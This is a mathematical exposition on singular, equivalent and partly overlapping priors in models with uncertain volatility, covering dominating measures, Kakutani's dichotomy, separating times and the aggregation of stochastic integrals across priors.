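X = Y quasi-surely means that L(X = Y) = 1 and H(X = Y) = 1. The first equation concerns only paths in S_L, because all other paths together are null under L, and the second concerns only paths in S_H, so neither constrains the other. For example, let X be the larger of B₁ and 0, where B₁ is the endpoint of the path, and let Y equal X on S_L and 0 elsewhere. Under L the two variables are almost surely equal, but under H they differ whenever the path ends above zero, which has probability 1/2. An identity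 therefore has to be checked under both L and H, whereas one check would be enough with two constant drifts.

The split also lets a modeller choose any random variable for L and any other for H, then define a single X that equals the first on S_L and the second everywhere else. Soner and colleagues apply this to stochastic integrals, whose usual construction depends on the prior. For two singular priors, this immediately gives a single integral, because changing an integral outside a set that carries a prior leaves it almost surely unchanged under that prior. With uncountably many priors, a function pieced together in this way may not be measurable.

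A model parameter therefore becomes a random variable. Let V be the limit of Vₙ where it exists, and 0 elsewhere. Then √V is almost surely 0.1 under L and 0.2 under H. The random variable √(2V/π) almost surely equals the expected value of |B₁| under each prior, which is 0.0798 under L and 0.1596 under H.

Adding an unknown constant drift does not create more pieces. Klein and Köstenberger consider the Black–Scholes model of a share price with constant but uncertain drift and volatility. Over a finite horizon, two of these priors are equivalent if they have the same volatility and singular otherwise, so the volatility alone determines which set of paths carries a prior.

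Models with random volatility can also produce singular priors. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) gives the example of the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross process, a common model for a variance that changes over time, in which a coefficient ξ controls how strongly the variance fluctuates. The quadratic variation of the variance process up to time t is ξ² times the integral of the variance up to t. Dividing the quadratic variation by this integral recovers ξ² from a single path, so two different values of ξ give singular laws as long as the variance stays positive.

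### Why an uncountable singular family has no dominating measure

Now let the volatility be any constant σ in [0.1, 0.2]. Let P^σ be the corresponding law and S^σ the event that Vₙ converges to σ². These uncountably many events are disjoint. Any probability measure Q can give positive probability to only countably many of them, so Q(S^σ) = 0 for some σ. Since P^σ(S^σ) = 1, Q does not dominate the family.

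The result requires only that the priors be pairwise singular. Suppose Q dominates such a family. As in the proof of Halmos and Savage's theorem, for each prior P, let D(P) be the event where the density of P with respect to Q is positive. Inside D(P), P and Q have the same null events. Q(D(P)) is positive, since otherwise P would give the whole space probability zero.

Any two priors P and P′ in the family are singular, so some event A has P(A) = 1 and P′(A) = 0. The part of D(P) outside A is null under P and hence under Q. Likewise, the part of D(P′) inside A is null under P′ and hence under Q. So the overlap of D(P) and D(P′) is null under Q.

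For each whole number m, at most m priors can have Q(D(P)) ≥ 1/m, because m + 1 events of that size with null overlaps would have a total probability above 1. Every prior satisfies this inequality for some m, so the family is a countable union of finite sets and is therefore countable. Klein and Köstenberger use the same counting argument for finite measures in general.

By contrast, the average of the measures in a finite singular family always dominates the family. A statement holds almost surely under (L + H)/2 exactly when it holds almost surely under both L and H, so it is still two separate claims, one about each set of paths.

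The counting argument fails if Q may have infinite total mass. Liebrich and colleagues point out that one can add up all the priors in 𝒫 by taking the supremum over sums of finitely many of them. The null events of this sum are exactly the polar events. "Quasi-surely" therefore always means "almost everywhere" under some measure, but that measure can be too large for the usual tools. For the set of all point masses on [0, 1], the sum is counting measure, which gives each event the number of points it contains.

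### Pairwise singular priors without disjoint carrying sets

The priors in a countable singular family P₁, P₂, ... can be assigned disjoint events, each with probability one under its own prior. For each pair i ≠ j, choose an event A_ij with probability one under P_i and zero under P_j. Let C_i be the intersection of the events A_ij over all j other than i. Because this intersection is countable, C_i has probability one under P_i, and it has probability zero under every other prior in the list. Removing all the other events C_j from each C_i makes the events disjoint without changing their probabilities under their own priors.

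Both steps rely on countable additivity, and with uncountably many priors there may be no way to choose the events. Take Lebesgue measure λ on [0, 1] (the uniform law) together with all the point masses δₓ. Any two of these measures are mutually singular, because different point masses are concentrated on different points, and λ gives {x} probability zero while δₓ gives it probability one.

We cannot choose disjoint carrying sets for λ and all the point masses δₓ with x in [0, 1] at once. The set for each δₓ must contain x, so together these sets cover [0, 1]. A set for λ disjoint from all of them would be empty and could not have probability one under λ.

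For the point masses alone, "quasi-surely" already means "at every point", so if X = Y almost surely under every δₓ, then X = Y almost surely under λ too. Adding λ to the point masses therefore brings no new requirement, whereas adding H to L adds a second condition to check.

Liebrich and colleagues describe the difference using *order supports*. An order support of a measure is an event S that carries the measure and for which every part of S that is null under the measure is polar. S_L is an order support of L for the pair of priors L and H, because any part of it that is null under L is also null under H. Lebesgue measure λ has no order support when the priors are the point masses, because any event that carries λ contains at least one point, and each point is null under λ but not polar.

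Counting measure on [0, 1] also shows this. Its only null set is the empty set, so every event null under counting measure is null under λ. But λ has no density with respect to counting measure. The density at x would have to equal λ({x}), which is 0 for every x, and a density of 0 everywhere would give [0, 1] probability zero. The Radon–Nikodym theorem does not apply because counting measure on [0, 1] is not a countable sum of finite measures.

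The same thing happens with paths. Suppose an analyst is sure that the volatility is constant but draws its value uniformly from [0.1, 0.2]. Under her law M, an event's probability is the average of its probabilities under the laws P^σ. M is singular to each P^σ, since S^σ has probability zero under M. But any event disjoint from carrying sets of all the P^σ has probability zero under every P^σ, and hence under M, so it cannot carry M. The laws P^σ and M together are therefore pairwise singular but have no system of disjoint carrying sets.

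### Singularity from unlimited data

The laws of Brownian paths with different volatilities are singular because even a short stretch of path contains infinitely many increments. An infinite sequence of independent observations has the same effect. For example, infinitely many tosses distinguish a fair coin from a biased one. If F and G are different laws for a single observation, some event A has F(A) ≠ G(A), and the long-run share of observations in A is almost surely F(A) under the first law and G(A) under the second. The laws of the two infinite sequences are therefore singular, however similar F and G are.

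Klein and Köstenberger work this out for independent normal observations with unknown mean μ and variance σ². The average of the first n observations tends to μ, and the average of their squares tends to σ² + μ². (Their paper gives the second limit as σ², which is right only for mean zero, but the sets defined by the correct limits are still disjoint for different parameters.) If the variances are positive, Lebesgue measure dominates the laws of any finite sample. No probability measure dominates the laws of the whole sequences, because they form an uncountable singular family. According to Klein and Köstenberger, the same reasoning covers any model whose parameter one can estimate with almost sure convergence, even if the observations are not independent.

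The law of large numbers is less helpful when the observations follow different laws. For independent observations, a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 settles the matter. Let the k-th observation have density fₖ under one model and gₖ under the other, and suppose that these two laws are equivalent for every k. Their *affinity* is

ρₖ = ∫ √(fₖ gₖ).

It lies between 0 and 1, equals 1 only if the two laws are the same, and would be 0 only if they were singular. Let F and G now be the laws of the whole sequence under the two models. Kakutani's theorem says that F and G must be either equivalent or singular. They are equivalent if the infinite product ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃... is positive, and singular if it is zero.

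Suzuki quotes the theorem in this form in the *Osaka Journal of Mathematics*. Okamura (2020), in *An equivalence criterion for infinite products of Cauchy measures*, states it with logarithms, so that the laws are equivalent if the sum of −log ρₖ is finite and singular if it is infinite. Klein and Köstenberger reverse the condition and give a positive product as the criterion for singularity. This must be a slip, because two identical models have affinities that are all 1, and the product of 1 would then make a law singular to itself.

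The proof uses the likelihood ratio Zₙ, which is the joint density of the first n observations under G divided by their joint density under F. Because the observations are independent, the expected value of √Zₙ under F is Rₙ = ρ₁ρ₂...ρₙ.

Suppose first that Rₙ tends to zero. Markov's inequality gives F(Zₙ ≥ 1) ≤ Rₙ. The probability G(Zₙ < 1) is the expected value under F of Zₙ restricted to the event Zₙ < 1. On that event Zₙ is at most √Zₙ, so G(Zₙ < 1) ≤ Rₙ. Because Rₙ tends to zero, we can choose sample sizes n₁ < n₂ < ... at which Rₙ is at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, Zₙ is at least 1 at only finitely many of these sizes almost surely under F, and below 1 at only finitely many almost surely under G. The event that Zₙ is at least 1 at infinitely many of these sizes therefore has probability zero under F and one under G.

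Now suppose the infinite product is positive. For m < n, the expected value of (√Zₙ − √Zₘ)² under F is 2 − 2ρₘ₊₁...ρₙ. This tends to zero as m grows, because the product of the later factors tends to 1. So √Zₙ converges in mean square, and the square of its limit is a density of G with respect to F. Exchanging the roles of F and G shows that F also has a density with respect to G.

Suppose the observations are normal with variance 1, and the k-th has mean 0 under F and aₖ under G. The affinity for the k-th observation is exp(−aₖ²/8), so the two laws are equivalent if the squares aₖ² have a finite sum and singular otherwise. With aₖ = 1/k, the product of the affinities is about 0.81 and the laws are equivalent. With aₖ = 1/√k, the sum is infinite and the laws are singular, although the average of the observations tends to 0 under both.

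Okamura finds the same condition for Cauchy laws, whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean. If all scales equal 1, shifting the k-th observation by aₖ for every k gives an equivalent law exactly when the sum of the aₖ² is finite. His general criterion allows the scales to change as well. For each observation, it adds the squared difference in location to the squared difference in scale, then divides the total by the product of the two scales. The laws are equivalent if these terms have a finite sum and singular otherwise.

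LePage and Mandrekar (1972), in *Equivalence-Singularity Dichotomies from Zero-One Laws*, observe that such all-or-nothing results appear in several settings where two probability measures are equivalent at every finite stage. They trace these results to zero-one laws, which are theorems that certain limiting events must have probability 0 or 1. They use these laws to derive both Kakutani's theorem and a similar theorem for Gaussian measures.

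Without a zero-one law, two laws that have the same null events at every finite stage can be neither equivalent nor singular in the limit. Suppose we choose with equal probability between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 1/3, then toss the chosen coin forever. For any finite number of tosses, the resulting mixture has the same null events as the fair-coin law. Over infinitely many tosses, the share of heads converges to 1/3 with probability 1/2 under the mixture and probability zero under the fair-coin law, so the two are not equivalent. They are not singular either, because the fair-coin law is a component of the mixture.

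### How much a finite record reveals

The affinity also measures how well one can distinguish two priors with limited data. For two normal laws with mean zero and standard deviations σ and τ, it is

√( 2στ / (σ² + τ²) ).

The length of the time step cancels, so for n equal increments of a Brownian path, the affinity between volatilities σ and τ is this value raised to the power n. The table gives the result for L and H and for two volatilities that are much closer together.

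| Number of increments | Volatilities 0.1 and 0.2 | Volatilities 0.19 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.9993 |
| 10 | 0.328 | 0.993 |
| 250 | about 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻⁴⁸⁴ | 0.0014 |

If someone guesses which of two priors produced the data by picking the one with the higher likelihood, the error probabilities under the two priors add up to at most the affinity. With 250 daily increments, roughly a year of trading, confusing 0.1 with 0.2 is practically impossible. Yet the two laws of these 250 increments are equivalent, because every list of 250 numbers has positive density under both. So a statement about the daily values alone holds almost surely under L exactly when it does under H. The two priors become singular only when the whole path is available.

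Drift behaves differently because sampling the path more often does not make two constant drifts easier to distinguish. If two priors have the same volatility σ and their constant drifts differ by m, the affinity between the laws of the increments over n equal time steps in [0, 1] is exp(−m²/(8σ²)) for every n. With σ = 0.1 and m = 0.05, it is about 0.97.

### The objection that volatility is easy to estimate

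If a path reveals its volatility, one may doubt that uncertainty about volatility can last. Epstein and Ji report a version of this objection specific to singular priors. A critic may say that if priors are not equivalent, "one can discriminate between them readily", so economists lose nothing of empirical relevance by admitting only equivalent priors.

In their companion paper, *Ambiguous volatility and asset pricing in continuous time* (2013), Epstein and Ji agree that if a decision maker considered only two constant volatilities, observations over a short interval would soon eliminate the ambiguity. They answer the rest of the objection as they answer the general doubt about ambiguous volatility, by saying that it presumes a stationary environment. They are interested in a decision maker who forms beliefs at time t about what comes next, when the factors behind volatility vary over time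 and she understands them poorly.

Two priors illustrate the reply. Under the first, volatility is 0.1 throughout [0, 1]. Under the second, it is 0.1 until time 1/2 and 0.2 afterwards. The quadratic variation at time 1 is 0.01 under the first prior and 0.025 under the second, so the priors are singular. But they give the same law to the path up to time 1/2. An observer with a perfect record of the path up to that time knows the past volatility exactly but has no evidence for one prior over the other. She can tell them apart only after time 1/2, which may be too late for a decision that depended on which prior was right.

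Epstein and Ji's model allows for learning. Volatility lies in an interval that can change over time and depend on the path so far in almost any way, so a calm year may narrow the interval for the next one. How far the past restricts the future depends on what the decision maker believes. If she believes that volatility follows a stationary process with a few unknown parameters, a long record will identify them and the critic is right. But she learns nothing about future volatility from a record of any length if she is confident only of the bounds. Past data alone cannot settle this disagreement, because priors that differ only about the future fit the data equally well.

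The affinities in the table show that singularity is a poor sign that two priors are easy to distinguish, though the critic also treats it as one. The laws of 250 daily increments with volatilities 0.1 and 0.2 are equivalent and very easy to distinguish. The laws of the whole path with volatilities 0.19 and 0.20 are singular, but with 250 daily increments the two error probabilities of any rule add up to at least 0.47, compared with 1 for blind guessing. Admitting only equivalent priors would also rule out uncertainty between 0.19 and 0.20, even in a stationary market where a year of daily prices doesn't settle which volatility is correct.

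## Priors that are neither equivalent nor singular

Two laws of a Brownian path that differ only in a bounded drift are equivalent, while the laws L and H, with constant volatilities 0.1 and 0.2, are singular. Many models contain pairs of priors between these extremes, which share their null events on one part of the space and are singular on the rest. Such pairs appear when a modeller averages priors or lets volatility depend on the path.

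### Averages of priors

Suppose Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P, so some event A has P(A) = 0 and Q(A) > 0. Let R = (P + Q)/2. Then R(A) > 0, so P and R are not equivalent. They are not singular either, because R(B) ≥ P(B)/2 for every event B, so any event with probability one under P has probability at least 1/2 under R.

A set of priors is *convex* if it contains all weighted averages of its members. If two members P and Q of a convex set are not equivalent, the set also contains their average R. At least one of P and Q then forms a pair with R that is neither equivalent nor singular.

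Each average (1 − t)L + tH, with t strictly between 0 and 1, is neither equivalent nor singular to L. L is absolutely continuous with respect to the average, but the average's absolutely continuous part with respect to L is only (1 − t)L, which has mass 1 − t. The averages are all equivalent to each other, because an event is null under any one of them exactly when it is null under both L and H. Absolute continuity can also fail in both directions. If M is the law with volatility 0.15, then (L + M)/2 and (M + H)/2 are not singular, because they share the component M/2, but each gives probability 1/2 to an event that is null under the other.

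Modellers often work with convex sets because adding averages of the priors changes little. It leaves the polar events and the highest and lowest expected values of a bet unchanged, since the expected value under an average lies between the expected values under its components. Liebrich and colleagues describe a framework by Bouchard and Nutz for markets that trade at discrete dates, in which the modeller must supply a convex set of laws for the next price at every date and after every price history.

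The main example is a robust binomial model. Over one step, the price is multiplied by u with probability π and by d with probability 1 − π, where u, d and π can take any values in given intervals. The modeller then adds averages of these laws, but some pairs are neither equivalent nor singular even before that. Two one-step laws with the same two factors and different π are equivalent, and two with no factor in common are singular. A law with factors 1.1 and 0.9 and a law with factors 1.1 and 0.8, where each factor has probability 1/2, are neither.

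The overlap can shrink quickly over time. If these two laws apply independently at every step, the only price history possible under both is the one in which the price always rises by 10%. Its probability is 2⁻ᵀ after T steps, or about 0.001 after ten. The two laws become singular only over infinitely many steps.

### Volatility that depends on the path

Let U be the event that a path on [0, 1] is above zero at time 1/2, and let D be its complement. Let K be the law of a path that has volatility 0.1 until time 1/2, and from then on has volatility 0.2 on U and 0.1 on D. Both events have probability 1/2 under L and under K.

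On D the two laws coincide, meaning that L(A ∩ D) = K(A ∩ D) for every event A. On U they are singular, because the quadratic variation at time 1 is 0.01 under L and 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.025 under K. The Lebesgue decomposition of K with respect to L is therefore

K(A) = L(A ∩ D) + K(A ∩ U).

The first term is the absolutely continuous part. It has mass 1/2, and its density with respect to L is 1 on D and 0 on U. The second term is the singular part, also with mass 1/2. It is concentrated on the paths in U with quadratic variation 0.025, a set that is null under L. Exchanging L and K gives the decomposition of L with respect to K, whose two parts also have mass 1/2 each.

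Two random variables are quasi-surely equal under L and K if they are almost surely equal under each of three laws: L conditional on D, L conditional on U, and K conditional on U. These laws are pairwise singular and have the same polar events as the original pair. Klein and Köstenberger prove that a set of priors containing all its countable mixtures is dominated if and only if a countable singular family can replace it in a similar way.

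The masses need not be equal. At time 1/2 the path has a standard deviation of about 0.071, so if the volatility switches only when the path is above 0.1 at that time, the singular part has mass 0.079. In another example, the volatility rises permanently to 0.2 when the path first reaches 0.1. Under volatility 0.1, the path reaches that level before time 1 with probability 0.317, by the reflection principle, so the singular part has mass 0.317 and the absolutely continuous part has mass 0.683.

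In each of these examples, the two laws agree up to some moment that depends on the path. Criens and Urusov (2022), in *Separating Times for One-Dimensional Diffusions*, state a general theorem that any two laws P and Q on a space where information arrives over time have a *separating time*, a random time S. For every time t, if we consider only events known by time t, P and Q are equivalent on the event S > t and singular on the event S ≤ t. (Here, what is known by time t includes what the path does immediately afterwards.) *On the Martingale Property of Certain Local Martingales* (2009) credits the concept to Cherny and Urusov.

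For L and K, the separating time S is 1/2 on U, and the laws never separate on D. In general, the absolutely continuous part of Q at time t is Q restricted to the event S > t. Two laws are equivalent at time t if S > t almost surely under both, singular if S ≤ t almost surely under both, and neither if S ≤ t has a probability strictly between 0 and 1 under at least one of them.

Criens and Urusov calculate the separating time for a broad class of one-dimensional diffusions, which are continuous processes whose future depends on the past only through the current value. The separating time is roughly the first time the path reaches one of a fixed set of levels. Criens and Urusov want to cover prices that stick at a level, such as that of shares in Hansen Technologies, an Australian company. In June 2021 the company received a takeover offer of 6.50 Australian dollars a share, and its share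 price stayed close to one level until the bidder withdrew in September. Suppose two priors for such a price differ only in that, under one of them, the price spends a positive amount of time at exactly 6.50 once it gets there. The priors are then equivalent until the price first reaches 6.50 and singular afterwards. If the price may or may not reach 6.50 before the horizon, they are neither equivalent nor singular.

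### Drift and volatility together

Epstein and Ji build a set of priors that allows for uncertainty about both drift and volatility. In one dimension, the construction has four steps.

1. For each time t and each path ω, specify the set Θₜ(ω) of pairs (μ, σ) that the decision maker considers possible for the drift and volatility at that moment. This set can depend on the path up to time t.
2. A hypothesis θ selects one pair (μₜ, σₜ) from Θₜ(ω) at every time and along every path, using only the path so far.
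3. Solve the equation dXₜ = μₜ(X) dt + σₜ(X) dBₜ with X₀ = 0, where B is a Brownian motion. Hypotheses for which this equation lacks a unique solution driven by B are left out.
4. The law of the solution X is a prior P^θ. The set 𝒫 contains the priors P^θ for all remaining hypotheses.

Wiener measure supplies the Brownian paths in step 3, but it need not belong to 𝒫. Epstein and Ji also require that each Θₜ(ω) be closed and convex, that one bound hold for all the pairs, and that volatility stay above a positive level. They also restrict how Θₜ(ω) may vary with the path.

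The shape of Θₜ(ω) expresses how the decision maker thinks drift and volatility are related. If she sees no connection, it can be a rectangle, with one interval for the drift and another for the volatility. If she thinks they move together, Epstein and Ji suggest a curve

μ = μ_min + z, σ² = σ²_min + 2z/γ,

where γ > 0 is known and z ranges from 0 to some upper bound.

Epstein and Ji remark that if only the drift is uncertain, all the priors are equivalent, and if only the volatility is uncertain, "many" of them are mutually singular. When both are uncertain, nonequivalent priors prevail. A nonequivalent pair can be mutually singular or neither equivalent nor singular, and the rectangle with drift from −0.05 to 0.05 and volatility from 0.1 to 0.2 contains pairs of both kinds. The table compares several of its priors with L, which has drift 0 and volatility 0.1. The other priors have the same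 drift and volatility as L except where the table gives different values.

| Prior | Mass of its absolutely continuous part with respect to L | Relation to L |
|---|---|---|
| drift 0.05 | 1 | equivalent |
| drift 0.05, volatility 0.2 | 0 | singular |
| volatility 0.2 after time 1/2 if the path is then above zero (the law K) | 0.5 | neither |
| as K, with drift 0.05 after time 1/2 if the path is then not above zero | 0.5 | neither |
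| volatility 0.2 once the path has reached 0.1 | 0.683 | neither |

In the fourth row, the prior and L no longer coincide on D, but they are still equivalent there. By Girsanov's theorem, the density on D is exp(5(B₁ − B_{1/2}) − 0.0625).

If the drift is known, two different priors in 𝒫 are never equivalent, so every such pair is either singular or in between. If P^θ is absolutely continuous with respect to a prior P^θ′, the two must be the same. A path determines its volatility, so the volatility rule given by θ′, which holds P^θ′-almost surely, also holds P^θ-almost surely. The solution X for θ then also solves the equation for θ′, which has only one solution. The same argument works when drift and volatility move together along Epstein and Ji's curve, because the volatility then determines the drift.

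The set 𝒫 is not convex, even though Θₜ(ω) is. Convexity of Θₜ(ω) means that if volatilities 0.1 and 0.2 are possible at some moment, so is 0.15. Under the average (L + H)/2, volatility is either 0.1 throughout or 0.2 throughout, with equal probability, and this prior is not in 𝒫. Which volatility applies could be determined from the path immediately after time 0. By Blumenthal's zero-one law, any event determined by a Brownian motion immediately after time 0 has probability 0 or 1, so the volatility of the solution in step 3 cannot be picked at random from the two values at the start. It can be picked a moment later, for example by the sign of the path at time 0.001. Priors in 𝒫 therefore overlap because of hypotheses in which volatility depends on the path, and constant bounds on volatility allow such hypotheses.

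### What "typical" means

Epstein and Ji call their priors "typically nonequivalent", while Soner and colleagues write that under uncertain volatility "essentially all measures are orthogonal to each other" (that is, singular). The claim by Soner and colleagues is accurate if volatility is a fixed function of time, since two different functions then give singular laws over the whole horizon. But they also allow volatilities that change at random times to values that depend on the path so far. The law K has such a volatility, and it is not singular to L.

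Singular pairs can be typical, in a topological sense, among all pairs of laws on a space. A set is *comeagre* if it contains the intersection of countably many dense open sets. Topologists treat such sets as large and call their members *generic*. In *Orthogonality of measures and states*, Mejak (2022) studies laws on compact spaces without isolated points, such as [0, 1], under the topology of weak convergence. He proves that for any *analytic* family of pairwise singular laws (a regularity condition that every Borel set meets), the laws singular to all its members form a comeagre set. Taking a family with one member P shows that a generic law is singular to P.

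Two laws P and Q are singular exactly when the distance between them, defined as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to an event, is 1. Mejak notes that the pairs at distance greater than 1 − 1/n form an open set for each n, and the singular pairs are the intersection of these sets. The singular pairs are also dense, because any two laws are weak limits of laws on finitely many points, and in a space without isolated points these points can be moved slightly to make the two finite sets disjoint. Similarly, if two analysts round one normal law to different price grids, they get singular laws even though both are close to the original.

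Which pairs are generic depends on the topology. If two laws count as close only when they give nearly the same probability to *every* event, then equivalent pairs are generic. They are dense, because one can replace P and Q by (1 − ε)P + εQ and (1 − ε)Q + εP, which are equivalent to each other and, for small ε, close to the originals. The equivalent pairs also form a countable intersection of open sets, because P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q exactly when, for every k, there is an n such that the part of P in excess of nQ has mass below 1/k. For fixed n and k, this inequality defines an open set of pairs.

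Pairs of priors that are neither equivalent nor singular are not generic in either topology. They are still common in models, because modellers average priors and write rules that give the same behaviour in some circumstances and different behaviour in others, rather than drawing laws at random from the space of all laws.

### Choices must agree on the overlap

With the singular laws L and H, a modeller can choose any random variable for each prior and combine the two into one. With L and K, she can combine her choices X_L and X_K only if they are almost surely equal on D. This is because the combined variable X must equal X_L almost surely under L and X_K almost surely under K, and the two laws coincide on D. If X_L and X_K are almost surely equal there, she can let X equal X_K on the paths in U with quadratic variation 0.025, and X_L everywhere else.

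This rules out some combinations that were possible for L and H. For those two priors, a function of the quadratic variation almost surely equaled the expected value of |B₁| under each prior. No random variable can do the same for L and K, because the expected value is about 0.080 under L and 0.103 under K, and the variable would have to take both values on D.

The available information can add further restrictions. Suppose the modeller wants to forecast at time 1/2 the square of the path's change over the remaining half. The expected value is 0.005 under L, while under K it is 0.005 on D and 0.02 on U. The two forecasts agree on D, so a single random variable matches both, but its value on U depends on the volatility after time 1/2. A forecast that uses only the path up to time 1/2 cannot match both, because that part of the path has the same law under L and K.

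Soner and colleagues include this restriction in their *consistency condition* for processes. If two priors give the same probabilities to all events known by a possibly random time τ, the processes chosen for these priors must almost surely agree up to τ. They also define the *agreement set* of two volatility processes up to a given time as the set of paths along which the two have not yet differed. For the volatility rules behind L and K, the agreement set up to time 1 is D.

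When volatility depends on the path in a complicated way, it can be hard to determine where priors overlap. For each volatility process, Liebrich and colleagues consider the event that the path's quadratic variation grows at the rate determined by that process, which has probability one under the corresponding prior. They note that with such complicated dependence, this event is generally not an order support, and the intersections of such events are difficult to control.

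A prior that overlaps with others does not always add new quasi-sure requirements. Let J be the law with volatility 0.1 until time 1/2 and 0.2 afterwards, whatever the path does. L and J are singular, and K coincides with L on D and with J on U. An event that is null under both L and J is therefore null under K, so adding K to these two priors leaves the polar events unchanged. Soner and colleagues prove a similar result for a large class of volatility processes that switch, depending on the path, among processes from a simpler class.

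### Half uniform, half point mass

A family of priors can lack a dominating measure even when no two of its members are singular. Let λ be the uniform law on [0, 1] and, for each x in [0, 1], let

Rₓ = λ/2 + δₓ/2.

Under Rₓ, a fair coin decides whether the outcome is x or a uniform draw.

No two of these priors are equivalent, since for x ≠ y the event {x} has probability 1/2 under Rₓ and zero under R_y. No two are mutually singular either, because any event with probability one under Rₓ also has probability one under λ, so it has probability at least 1/2 under R_y. The absolutely continuous part of Rₓ with respect to R_y is λ/2, and the singular part is δₓ/2.

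The family is not dominated, because Rₓ({x}) = 1/2 for each x and no probability measure gives positive probability to every point. This remains true if the point mass has a much smaller weight, such as 0.01, even though any two priors in the family then differ by at most 0.01 in the probability they give to any event.

Only the empty event is polar, since any event that contains x has probability at least 1/2 under Rₓ. The point masses δₓ are concentrated on disjoint sets but have the same polar events, so the quasi-sure statements do not determine whether the priors overlap.

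Bets still have different values under the two families. The upper probability of a nonempty event A is 1 for the point masses and (1 + λ(A))/2 for the priors Rₓ. The lowest expected value of a bounded payoff f is the infimum of f for the point masses. For the priors Rₓ, it is halfway between that infimum and the average of f under λ.

The families also differ in their order supports. Each point mass δₓ has the order support {x}, but no Rₓ has an order support, for the same reason that λ has none when the priors are the point masses. Liebrich and colleagues use the fact that one can replace a set of priors with another that has the same polar events and better supports.

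Such a replacement may affect which choices can be combined into one random variable. For each x, let Xₓ be the random variable that is 1 at x and 0 elsewhere. Under the point masses, the constant 1 matches every Xₓ, because only the value at x matters under δₓ. Under the priors Rₓ, any two choices Xₓ and X_y agree almost surely on the overlap, since they differ only at x and y, which have probability zero under λ. But this pairwise agreement is not enough to combine all the choices into one random variable. Such a variable would have to equal 1 at every x, because Rₓ gives {x} positive probability, and 0 almost everywhere under λ.

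## Combining answers found under each prior separately

Most theorems of probability fix one measure. A modeller with a set of priors 𝒫 can apply such a theorem under each prior P separately and obtain a random variable X^P, which is determined only up to a P-null event. *Aggregation* means finding one random variable X, an *aggregator*, that equals X^P almost surely under P for every P in 𝒫.

Stochastic integrals are the main reason for studying this problem. A Brownian path B is too rough for the usual path-by-path integral of a process H against it. One instead approximates H by step processes, whose integrals are finite sums, and takes the limit of these sums in mean square. This limit depends on the measure and is unique only up to a null event.

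Sometimes one formula gives the answer under every prior. Let P^σ again be the law of Brownian motion on [0, 1] with constant volatility σ, and let V be the quadratic variation of the path at time 1, which equals σ² almost surely under P^σ. By Itô's formula, the integral of B against itself is (B₁² − σ²)/2 under P^σ. The random variable (B₁² − V)/2 therefore equals the integral under every P^σ, but most integrands have no such formula.

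Choices for overlapping priors can conflict, as they did for the laws L and K. A family of choices is *consistent* if, for any two priors P and P′, some random variable equals X^P almost surely under P and X^P′ almost surely under P′. Only consistent families can have an aggregator.

For a dominated set of priors, consistency is enough to combine the answers into one variable X. Let P₁, P₂, ... be the countable list of priors from the Halmos–Savage theorem, P* their mixture, and D(P) the event where P has a positive density with respect to P*. Define X as X^P₁ on D(P₁), as X^P₂ on the part of D(P₂) outside D(P₁), and so on. X is measurable because it has only countably many pieces. Any prior P has the same null events as Pₙ on the overlap of D(P) and D(Pₙ), so by consistency X^P and X^Pₙ agree there almost surely. The events D(Pₙ) together cover everything except a polar event, so X equals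 X^P almost surely under P.

### Two ways to fail

Without domination, a consistent family may have no aggregator. Let 𝒫 consist of all point masses δₓ on [0, 1], and let A be a non-Borel subset of [0, 1]. For each x, let the function for δₓ be the constant 1 if x lies in A and the constant 0 otherwise. This family is consistent, since a Borel function can take any values at two given points. But an aggregator would have to be a Borel function equal to 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, which is impossible because A is not Borel.

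The same failure occurs with volatility. Let σ range over [0.1, 0.2], let A be a non-Borel subset of that interval, and let the answer under P^σ be 1 if σ lies in A and 0 otherwise. The expected value of a bounded Borel random variable under P^σ is a Borel function of σ. An aggregator's expected value would be 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, which is not a Borel function, so no aggregator exists. These choices are artificial, but many definitions use suprema over uncountably many random variables, which can also fail to be measurable.

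When the set of priors contains the uniform law λ as well as the point masses δₓ on [0, 1], answers can agree in pairs and still have no aggregator. Suppose the answer is 0 under every δₓ and 1 under λ. The function that is 0 at x and 1 elsewhere matches the answers for λ and δₓ, and the constant 0 matches those for any two point masses. But an aggregator would have to be 0 at every point, so it could not be 1 almost surely under λ. Admitting more events does not help, because the point masses already determine the aggregator's value at every point.

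### Cutting the space into pieces

Soner, Touzi and Zhang solve the problem for volatility by restricting how volatility can depend on the path. Their *separability* condition, which Cohen describes for the one-dimensional case, starts with a generating class of simple volatility processes, such as all deterministic ones. A separable volatility process switches among members of this class at random times, each of which can take only countably many values. At each switch, the modeller divides the paths into countably many groups according to what is known by then, and assigns one member of the class to each group. The law K fits this description because its volatility can switch only at time 1/2, when the paths are divided into two groups.

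Each separable prior therefore involves only countably many members of the generating class. Over a given horizon, the laws of any two members are carried by sets that are either identical or disjoint. We can glue random variables along all these sets at once, even when there are uncountably many, if we count a function as measurable whenever, for each prior P, it equals a Borel function outside a P-null event.

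Cohen points out that this condition is specific to volatility. Models in discrete time, for example, have no such process to index the priors. He replaces it with a condition that makes sense on any space. The set 𝒫 has the *Hahn property* if there is another set Φ of probability measures such that:

1. Φ and 𝒫 have the same polar events and, after completion under all their members, the same random variables.
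2. The measures φ in Φ have disjoint measurable carrying sets S_φ.
3. If a prior P gives zero probability to the part of an event A in every S_φ, then P(A) = 0.

Every φ-null event inside S_φ is null under all members of Φ, since the others are carried elsewhere, and so it is polar. All the priors are therefore absolutely continuous with respect to φ on S_φ, and one can combine the answers found under them there as in the dominated case. Adding up the results from all the pieces gives a function on the whole space that is measurable with respect to the completion under each φ, because φ gives probability one to a single piece. By the first condition, the function is then also measurable under the priors.

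Cohen's proof takes the supremum of all the choices X^P. As written, it omits the step of first setting each X^P to −∞ outside the order support of P. Without this step, the choice for one prior could exceed the correct value on the order support of another.

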